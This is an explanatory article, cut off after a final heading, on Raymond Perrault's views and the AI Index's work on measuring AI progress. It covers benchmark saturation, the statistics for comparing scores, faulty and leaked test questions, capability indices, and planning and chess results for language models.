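# Raymond Perrault on benchmark saturation and the difficulty of measuring AI progress

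## Raymond Perrault, the AI Index and why AI progress is hard to measure

Raymond Perrault is a computer scientist at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. He helps lead the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the technical progress and social effects of artificial intelligence. Since the Index began in 2017, he has argued in interviews and joint publications that AI progress is hard to measure and that test scores are a poor guide to what a system can do in practice.

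*Ray Perrault*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists his main research interests as natural language processing and speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or giving an order. He holds a doctorate from the University of Michigan and has been president of the Association for Computational Linguistics. He directed SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1988 to 2017, according to SRI (2026). He also helped lead CALO, a large project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, which set out to build an office assistant that would learn from its user. The voice assistant Siri came out of that work.

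### The AI Index and Perrault's part in it

The Index began inside the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford emeritus professor of computer science, had the idea and put together a steering committee that included Perrault, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. In the launch announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Shoham complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) split the available data into "how much" measures, such as conference attendance and venture capital, and "how good" measures, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems. Perrault's doubts mostly concern the "how good" measures, though some apply to both.

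The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, is 423 pages long and covers topics from data centers to public opinion. One chapter is on "responsible AI", the Index's heading for fairness, privacy, security and similar properties. The Index team collects and compares a lot of data from other organizations, including LinkedIn, GitHub and the research group Epoch AI. If a widely used test is flawed, the report's figures can be flawed too.

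SRI states that Perrault has co-chaired the steering committee since 2017, but *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) lists Shoham as chair and Perrault as "report coordinator". Shoham was still speaking as chair that December in VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019). Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Clark as co-chair from 2019 to 2024, and Perrault and Clark signed the introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) as co-directors. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California then replaced Clark, and she and Perrault signed the 2026 introduction as co-chairs. So Perrault has been on the committee since 2017, but he probably became co-chair at the very end of 2019 or later.

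Perrault's views on measurement have to come from a few interviews, introductions he signed with Clark or Gil, and reports with many authors. These sources deserve different weight. His interview answers are his own opinions, and he was willing to put his name to the introductions, but the findings in the reports are harder to attribute. The 2026 edition has 23 named authors and credits Perrault as a contributor to all nine chapters, but it does not identify who wrote which finding.

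### Benchmarks, accuracy and human baselines

Much of the recent argument about AI progress concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare these models.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes a test item that the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts presented at a workshop. The system has to complete "Father Chrostmas is also known as" with two words, and the right answer is "Santa Claus".

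Suppose a benchmark has 100 items like this one, all spelled correctly. A system gets one point for an item if its words match the answer key and nothing otherwise. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, so a system that gets 90 right has an accuracy of 90 percent and an error rate of 10 percent. If a group of people averages 95 on the same items, the human baseline is 95 percent. A different group, or the same group with less time, might well have scored differently.

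Potts deliberately misspelled "Christmas" to illustrate adversarial evaluation, in which testers look for items that are trivial for people and hard for machines. People read past the wrong letter at once, but the language systems of 2019 had a reasonable chance of getting the item wrong. Today's models handle such misspellings easily, so the example is now useful only for showing the method. Suppose the testers change one letter in each of the 100 items, and the system drops from 90 to 60 while people stay at 95. Both of the system's scores are correct, but anyone who had seen only the 90 would have thought it close to human level. Potts complained that researchers announced "human-level performance" on just this sort of evidence. He argued that such claims are always about a score on a narrow benchmark, though people tend to hear them as claims about a general human ability. He added that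 the comparisons often underestimate what people can do.

The first AI Index report appeared amid several results of this kind. *Artificial intelligence isn't as clever as we think*, a December 2017 article in The Verge, lists some of them. On ImageNet, a database of labeled photographs, people had an error rate of about 5 percent and the best machines 3 percent. Several systems could transcribe speech with as few wrong words as a human transcriber, but they could not recognize sarcasm or jokes. The article also quotes Perrault's comment to The New York Times: "The public thinks we know how to do far more ..."

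The Verge quotes Perrault's remark without any survey of what the public believed, so his claim about the public is an impression. His claim about what researchers knew how to do had better support. MIT Technology Review, covering the same report, observed that a computer trained to classify images or recognize speech could do little else and could not adapt if the task changed slightly. Perrault's "now" referred to 2017, before today's large language models existed, so the remark can't be applied to them without new evidence.

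### Six problems from a Stanford workshop

A fuller statement came three years later. On October 30, 2019, the AI Index brought more than 150 specialists to Stanford, from fields including machine learning, economics and human rights, to discuss how to measure AI. Saurabh Mishra, then the Index's project manager, wrote up the results with Clark and Perrault. They grouped the difficulties under six headings of their own: defining AI, judging technical progress, using publication data, measuring economic effects, measuring social effects, and measuring the risks of systems in use. The examples come from the speakers, so Perrault did not necessarily agree with each of them.

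Estimates of AI spending depend on how AI is defined. Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worked on estimates for the US government. Grant and contract records often contain little description, and Page warned that officials may relabel existing programs with AI keywords, which would raise measured spending without any increase in AI research.

Mishra and colleagues argue that public datasets have both measured technical progress and driven it, because researchers work on whatever improves their scores. A team that spends years on one dataset may fit its quirks (overfitting) and report gains that don't hold elsewhere. Researchers also abandon datasets that have become too easy (saturation), which makes long-term progress hard to track. Accuracy also leaves out a good deal, including how much data and computation a system needs and whether it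 still works in a new domain. Mohsen Bayati of Stanford saw the effect in healthcare, where many methods with promising published results had not spread. A big reason was the mismatch between doing well on a metric and coping with real-world constraints.

Even with a fair test, it is not obvious who deserves credit for an advance. Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming pointed out that competitions usually reward only the best overall entry, and proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Say that program A solves 80 of 100 problems and program B solves 30, of which 20 are problems that A can't solve. Together they solve all 100. A ranking by total score makes A the winner and ignores B. The Shapley value averages what each program adds over every order in which the two could arrive:

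- A adds 80 if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its share is 75.
- B adds 30 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 25.

The shares add up to 100, and B gets credit for the problems that only B can solve. Kotthoff also proposed a version that accounts for the order in which A and B appeared. If A appeared before B, A keeps the full 80 and B gets the 20 that it added. The method divides credit more fairly, but it relies on the given set of problems, so it can't correct for a bad benchmark.

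Publication data also depend on definitions. Yoan Mantha of the company Element AI counted 22,400 people who had published at one or more of 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. A search of LinkedIn profiles found 36,524 people who qualified as AI specialists by their own account. Neither figure is wrong, but a government planning its universities would get a rather different picture from each. Comparisons between countries likewise depend on the measure used. In the 2019 Index, Perrault and colleagues reported that China was publishing as many AI papers a year as Europe and had passed the United States in 2006, but that American papers still had about 50 percent more citation impact than Chinese ones.

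Economic effects are even harder to measure, since much of what companies put into AI never appears in official statistics. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School listed skills, data, computing power and new management practices as inputs on which statistical agencies don't regularly collect figures. Many corporate projects were also still trials and had no effect yet to measure. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. Evan Schnidman of the analytics firm Prattle tracked how often companies and central banks talked about AI, then recommended an index of which companies were using it, "as opposed to merely talking about it".

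The paper's clearest example of the difficulty of measuring social effects is a McKinsey collection of about 160 ways in which AI could serve social good. Monique Tuin reported that McKinsey had identified an actual deployment for only about a third of them, so a count of the whole collection would measure possible uses more than results. Risks may be hard to measure because of secrecy. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explained that governments classify information about autonomous weapons, which leaves researchers with news reports, company websites and opinion polls. One 2018 poll across 28 countries found that 61 percent of people opposed such weapons, but it doesn't show how many of the weapons exist or how they behave.

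Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco gave a more general explanation for all this. Any metric is a proxy for something else that people care about, and the more importance they attach to the metric, the more reason others have to game it. This is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Her examples included the gap between benchmark tasks and real applications. The economist Susan Athey, who opened the workshop, was more hopeful about proxies. Someone who wants to know whether a school program raises earnings cannot wait ten years to find out, and needs a short-term measure that predicts the later result. Together, the two talks suggest that a benchmark can reasonably be artificial, provided someone has checked that its scores predict performance on the work that matters.

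### Perrault's own answers

The three authors discussed the workshop in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview that names the speaker of each answer. Perrault began by saying that people who want more government funding may pick numbers to show that a country is underinvesting in AI, while others pick different numbers to show that it is already spending heavily and to great effect.

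Officials can report very different figures for AI spending without lying, because the boundary of AI is so loose. Perrault's example was the self-driving car, which depends on AI even though AI is a fairly small share of the cost of building one. An official who counts the whole investment as AI spending will report a much larger figure than one who counts only the AI. Perrault did not regard the blurred boundary as a fault in the field, though it makes spending hard to track. AI has always borrowed from logic, linguistics, psychology and statistics, and he called it progress that many advances now come from people in the fields that apply AI.

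Perrault wanted measures of performance to cover more than accuracy. Speech recognition had become practical, he said, because developers could collect many more speech samples and apply more computing power to them. That raises the question of whether a rival could do the same job with less data and computing power, and whether the system still works on real-world data that differ from its training data. Clark put more emphasis on standard units. He compared AI to a car industry that had never agreed on horsepower, where one company advertises "foxpower" and another "flypower". Like Perrault, he distrusted a single score, because a face recognition system can do well on average and still be bad at recognizing one group.

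Perrault was most doubtful about economic effects. Productivity growth had been lagging despite technical advances, which he explained partly by saying that not every use of AI has economic consequences. A person can now ask a phone far more questions in a day than before, but he left open whether that makes them more productive than when they had to look up the answers. He also remarked that Google describes itself as an AI company, yet no one really knows how much of its revenue comes from AI. Slow growth in the figures available in 2020 could have meant that AI was not yet very useful, or that it was useful in ways the statistics did not capture, and Perrault's examples do not settle which.

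## Benchmark saturation and the search for harder tests

One obstacle that Mishra, Clark and Perrault described in 2020 was that researchers abandon datasets that have become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has since defined this problem exactly. A benchmark is saturated when its best models score so close together that chance could explain the differences, and those scores are near the highest that models can reach on the test. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, the benchmark is only stagnated, and it may become useful again once someone builds a better kind of model.

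This definition does not depend on the human baseline. A test can still rank models that have all passed that baseline if they differ measurably.

### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and model A gets 93 percent of them right and model B 92 percent. Another 500 questions of the same kind would produce slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy s on n questions it is √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 1.1 points for A and 1.2 points for B. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.2²), which is about 1.7 points. Researchers usually want a difference of about twice its standard error before they rule out chance, so A would need a lead of about 3.3 points instead of 1.

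This calculation doesn't use the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose both got 455 right and both got 30 wrong. Of the other 15, A got 10 right and B got the remaining 5. Only those 15 questions help decide which model is better. Comparing the models question by question cuts the standard error to about 0.8 points, but A's lead is still too small to show that it is better.

Two sets of scores in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, show why the number of questions matters. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real software problems. On a February 2026 leaderboard that ran every model with the same supporting software, the best model solved 76.8 percent and the fifth best 72.8 percent. The standard error of that difference, again treating the results as independent, is about 2.7 points, so the test could not reliably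 separate first place from fifth. The scores were also far below 100, which looks like stagnation. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The best model scored 91.2 percent and the fifth best 88.6 percent. This gap is smaller, but its standard error is only about 0.4 points, so the gap is more than six times as large as the error.

### Saturation in the AI Index

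Saturation became a top takeaway of the Index with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), which reported that yearly gains on many benchmarks had become marginal and that new benchmarks were saturating faster than old ones had.

The well-known remarks on benchmark saturation from 2023 are Vanessa Parli's, not Perrault's. Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that the team had analyzed about 50 benchmarks and left some out of the report because they showed so little progress. The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91 percent in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. With ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference is nearly 0.2 points, so the gain may have been chance. In Parli's other example, a test of questions about images, the top model scored 84.3 percent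 and people about 80. This is weaker evidence, because passing the human baseline does not make a benchmark saturated. Parli wanted broader tests that would also cover problems such as bias and toxicity, since ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks and still gave people wrong answers.

Perrault and Clark drew a similar contrast in their introduction to the 2023 report, without mentioning saturation. They wrote that new models were beating earlier results on many benchmarks, "old and new", but were also biased, easy to trick into harmful uses and prone to hallucination (presenting false statements as fact). Perrault also discussed that year's findings on Ben Lorica's podcast The Data Exchange, according to insideBIGDATA's *On Language Models, Scaling Laws, Reasoning, Multimodal Models, and Ethical AI*. In their 2024 introduction, he and Clark wrote that AI systems now routinely exceeded human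 performance on standard benchmarks. In its first takeaway from that edition, Stanford HAI added that AI still trailed people at competition mathematics, visual common sense and planning.

By 2025 the Index team was describing once-standard tests such as GSM8K, a set of school math problems, as saturated. That July, Parli chaired a panel on the report and asked Perrault what challenges remained when systems were doing so well on benchmarks. According to Lee, in *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel*, he answered that the main one was making AI as reliable as its users expect. He said a poem from ChatGPT only has to be amusing, but an approximate answer is no good to someone who wants data from a database. He then turned to failures of reasoning. He did not discuss saturation itself, though his answer suggests why it can mislead. If every leading model scores 93 percent on a test,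 the test may be useless for ranking them, but the remaining errors still matter to someone who needs every answer to be right.

Perrault and Yolanda Gil were much more direct in their 2026 introduction. They wrote that the leading models were nearly indistinguishable and that it was hard to keep the tools for evaluating them relevant. "Benchmarks are saturating, frontier labs are disclosing less", they wrote, adding that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. These problems compound one another, because when scores are nearly equal, small undisclosed differences in how a company ran a test can decide the ranking.

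### How long the harder tests lasted

Researchers introduced three demanding benchmarks in 2023. MMMU has college-level questions that combine text with images, GPQA has graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find online, and SWE-bench is the larger set of problems from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. According to the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the best scores rose within a year by 18.8 percentage points on MMMU, 48.9 on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench. By the end of 2025 the top score on GPQA's hardest subset was 93 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. In February 2026 the leading model on MMMU scored 88.2 percent, just below the best human expert's 88.6 percent.

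In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60 percent to "close to 100%" in a year. Those figures are percentages of the human baseline, not of the tasks. The best systems in the same chapter solved about 77 percent of the tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to stay difficult, with 2,700 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects. The best score rose from 8.8 percent in the 2025 Index to 38.3 percent in the 2026 edition. A second gain of the same size would close about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

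ARC-AGI instead tests the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on the second version. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts the model in unfamiliar interactive environments. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at launch people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 percent.

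In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Which model ranks higher therefore depends on which OpenAI result one uses. These scores measure a model together with the software around it, so a comparison is fair only if the software is also comparable. Even on the standard setup, the benchmark went from nearly unsolved to mostly solved in eight months.

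### A study of 60 benchmarks

These are famous cases, and they may not be typical. Akhtar and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one they took the score of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

They then turned R into a saturation index, S = exp(−R²). If the top five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is about 0.02. The researchers counted an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

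The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers did not want the largest ones to dominate, so they used the square root of the number of questions in the formula instead of the number itself. This makes the standard errors much larger than usual. If the 93 and 92 percent in the earlier example were the first and fifth scores, the standard error would be 7.9 points instead of 1.7, and S would be 0.98. With the usual formula, S would be just under 0.70, and the benchmark would narrowly miss the "high" category. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula on their data, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than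 the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling. It measures how closely the top models' scores cluster, so it can be high even when they all do badly. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated.

The researchers then compared benchmarks with different designs:

- Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.
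- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice, with 31 benchmarks of one kind and 28 of the other.
- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones. They were also 16 months younger on average, which probably explains most of the difference.
- Benchmarks that experts had put together held up better than others of similar age.
- Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this result comes from the formula, which gives a larger test a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.

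Age was the other consistent factor. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55 percent of those more than five years old. The difference was not statistically significant in this simple comparison, and the most striking result may be that so many new tests were already saturated. The researchers recommend larger and harder tests, regular replacement of questions, published error margins, and rules set in advance for when to retire a benchmark.

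### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A benchmark's real ceiling may be below 100 percent, because some questions have wrong answer keys or no clear answer. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier estimate that about 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. In the set they used, 88 of 997 questions were labeled invalid. Removing them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale, where a strong model makes few real mistakes and bad answer keys may account for most of the points it loses.

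Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Truong and colleagues look for suspicious patterns in many models' answers. If strong models tend to miss a question and weak ones tend to get it right, the question is probably faulty. Experts then check the most suspicious questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 percent of the questions it flagged were invalid.

The 2026 AI Index appears to have misreported this study. Its highlights include the claim that error rates on popular benchmarks run as high as 42 percent, the figure it gives for GSM8K. But the Index's own chart is labeled "Precision@50", which means the share of invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious, not in the whole benchmark. The chart also most likely shows counts printed as percentages. Any share of 50 questions is an even percentage, yet the chart includes 9, 23 and 31, and 42 out of 50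 is 84 percent, the highest precision that Truong and colleagues report. Nothing connects Perrault with this figure in particular.

Leaked questions distort scores in the other direction, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on text that contains the test questions may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. The Index team mentions an accusation, which Meta disputed, that the company trained Llama 4 on benchmark test data. Both problems can affect the same test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail, many have faulty checks that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code models had seen in training. The scores clustered in the 70s may therefore be closer to the test's real ceiling than they look.

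### Epoch AI's reply

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue in a podcast that saturation is less alarming than it seems. Burnham's main point is that people still learn something from a saturated benchmark. If models score 100 percent on the day a test comes out, its makers learn that AI can do those tasks. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be good news, as long as the test is valid and the models have really mastered the task.

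Burnham also thinks that good tests can last. GPQA came out at the end of 2023, before today's reasoning models, and in his view it was not really saturated until the winter of 2025. Paid experts wrote its questions and tried to answer each other's. Burnham's rule of thumb is that if a person spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can be made into a benchmark. The task has to be useful because failures alone are easy to find. In March 2026, for example, the best model read only about half of a set of analog clocks correctly, compared with about 90 percent for people. Burnham is wary of tests built around such quirks because success on them may indicate little about a model's other abilities.

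A hard benchmark can now take months of work and millions of dollars. Adamczewski argues that people will pay for them because the results become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. That may be true of AI companies, but independent groups have less money. Perrault told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that the Index team had plenty of ideas for original work, but that funding limited how much it could do.

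Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, is an attempt to make difficulty adjustable. The model gets a program's documentation and can run the program, but can't see its code. It must write a new program that behaves exactly like the original. The makers can choose a target of ten lines or, in principle, several million. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The hardest task they had definitely completed had a reference version of about 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guessed that the task would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

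Adamczewski is less optimistic than Burnham about what these benchmarks measure. He says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models actually did. Epoch AI argues convincingly that people can keep making harder tests. Its argument does less to address the problem of tracking progress over many years, which Mishra, Clark and Perrault raised in 2020, because a series of short-lived benchmarks has no common scale.

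### The Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to supply that scale by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

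A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If two models have capabilities of 5 and 6 and every slope is 1, the formula gives them 99.3 and 99.8 percent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, too close to tell apart with a few hundred questions. On a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 6, it gives them 27 and 50 percent, so the same difference in capability is easy to detect. The method can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the two tests.

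Epoch AI's index still needs some unsaturated benchmarks to distinguish the newest models. Any leaked or faulty questions in the benchmark data also affect its scores. And it reduces ability to one number, which works only if models that are better at one thing are generally better at the rest. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on the index, but when Epoch AI's staff graded the two models' work on real tasks, the scores were 17 points apart.

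METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks. If a model completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 10 percent of three-day tasks, its horizon is eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

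The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon at up to 27 hours and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR used new, harder tasks to get the 27-hour figure, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Hours are easier to interpret than points on an index, and the scale has no fixed maximum. But a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. The tasks are also mostly software work with answers a computer can check, so the result may not carry over to work that is harder to judge. Time horizons can also saturate, because METR can measure a horizon only if it has tasks that the best models still fail, and each doubling requires tasks that take people twice as long.

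## Perrault's claims about weak reasoning and planning

Perrault's July 2025 remarks about failures of reasoning returned to an argument he had made more fully the year before in SRI's *The Future of AI*. That article lists hallucination among the flaws of large language models, then adds that they lack planning and symbolic reasoning. As an example, Perrault said he was surprised that models which had undoubtedly read many chess games were "still way worse at chess" than the simple programs on a phone. He did not expect an easy fix. Some models had already trained on essentially the whole internet, so there was little new text to add, and Google's Gemini Ultra had cost an estimated $191 million to train. He said that training with "the same fundamental algorithms we've got now" would not solve the fundamental problems.

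The remarks on chess and algorithms are Perrault's own words, while the sentence about planning and symbolic reasoning is SRI's and probably summarizes what he said. He predicts only what will happen if the methods stay the same, so a model that learned to plan by a new method would not prove him wrong.

### A planning problem with three blocks

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Symbolic reasoning means applying explicit rules to symbols one step at a time, as in algebra, so that anyone can check each step. The block-stacking problem requires both. *ARBOR* (2026) reprints the version that researchers give to language models, in which a hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

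Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Take C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A planner has to work out in advance that B must go onto C before A goes onto B. If it puts A on B as soon as A is free, it achieves half of the goal, but the hand then can't move B onto C without taking A off again. Looking ahead quickly gets harder as blocks are added, because three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501 and ten in nearly 59 million.

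### PlanBench and a much harder test

Researchers at Arizona State University turned such problems into a benchmark, PlanBench, in 2022. Its main test has 600 block-stacking problems. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 35.5 percent of them and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6 percent.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a variant called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but renames the objects and actions. "Pick up" might become "attack". A conventional planning program works just as well with the new names because it never used the meaning of the old ones. GPT-4o solved none of the renamed problems, so its earlier successes must have depended heavily on familiar wording. SRI's statement about planning fairly described the models of early 2024.

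In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model designed to reason through a problem before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of the renamed ones, and 23.6 percent of problems that needed at least 20 steps. The Index team concluded in 2025 that complex reasoning was still a problem, because models could not reliably solve arithmetic and planning tasks, especially ones larger than those in their training.

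Under the heading "PlanBench", Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solves just 21 of 45 block-stacking tasks. The figures come from a different test, so they don't show that models have become worse. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp built that test for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), using the domains of an international planning competition. PlanBench's usual block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

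Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, did not let the models use outside tools, and checked every plan with a validation program. They also ran a version in which random strings replaced all the names. They compared the models with conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
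|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is smaller than its standard error, about 13 tasks if the two results are independent, so this is best read as a tie. A tie is still remarkable, given that GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks with the random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized a familiar puzzle behind the names, so earlier exposure may have helped. In the four of eight domains where it never did, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the normal names.

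Conventional planners still have some clear advantages. They run on a single processor core, often for only seconds, while the language models need large clusters of chips. They are also much better at finding the shortest plan. Gemini's results vary a lot by domain. It solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while an older planner called LAMA solved 34.

More recent results on PlanBench itself are harder to interpret. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, used four of its problem sets, including the renamed blocks, with 50 problems from each. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent on its own. GPT-5.4 solved between 7 and 49 percent on its own, but 90 to 100 percent when it only had to translate the problem into a formal description for a conventional planner. The low scores are probably a poor measure of GPT-5.4's ability,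 because the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged about 77 percent on the same sets. Something in the setup may have lowered the larger model's scores. The study also used a language model to grade the answers, which is less dependable than using a validation program.

The best language models of 2026 can therefore plan, though none of these studies covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. The Index's narrower complaint about reliability is less outdated. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed almost a third of the competition-style tasks, and its plans still need checking.

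### Chess

If anything, Perrault's chess comparison overstated the ability of 2024's models. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most of them could barely compete with a program that chose legal moves at random. They attempted illegal moves or couldn't finish games within the 200-move limit. The leaderboard shows that reasoning models largely overcame both problems in 2025.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median grandmaster on the same scale has 2730. Under the standard Elo formula, a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

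1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For Gemini against the median grandmaster, d is 529 and the expected score is about 0.05, or five points in a hundred games. Chess programs are stronger than any grandmaster. When Google launched a contest for language models, it conceded in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialized programs would beat all of them "without a doubt". So the comparison with a phone still held for the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested in 2026.

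Losing to a chess program, however, is weak evidence that language models cannot plan. Kelly (2026) points out in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that conventional chess programs evaluate millions of positions per second. Language models don't work that way, and neither do human grandmasters, who can plan even though a chess program on a phone can beat them.

Comparing models with people is more informative. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 newly generated positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, no leading model found 40 percent of these moves. Epoch AI also tested five experienced players, and the two best got 75 percent. Each person saw only about 20 puzzles, so their scores could easily be off by ten points, but those two players were still well ahead of the models.

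Chess ability also varies surprisingly among models that are good at other things, so a high score in one kind of problem solving can be a poor guide to another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models play 40 games against each opponent. The models received no list of legal moves and lost the game after four illegal attempts in a row. On a scale that put the weakest model at 0, Gemini 3 Pro rated 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 236. That same month, Opus 4.5 led the SWE-bench Verified coding ranking in the AI Index. The coding result used a high-reasoning setting and the chess games used default settings, which may explain part of the contrast.

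Perrault was surprised that models had read so many chess games and still played badly. Evidence from 2026 supports him on this point. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a neural network that already played chess well, then trained the language model to answer questions about the network's representation of the board. The combined system then analyzed the positions its best candidate moves would lead to, merged those analyses into one explanation, and trained on the result. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's. It has roughly a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the leading models. The improvement came from a chess network and a better training method, not from more text. In the 2024 interview, SRI had promoted a related idea, small language models built around expert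 knowledge.

### Reasoning models and "the same fundamental algorithms"

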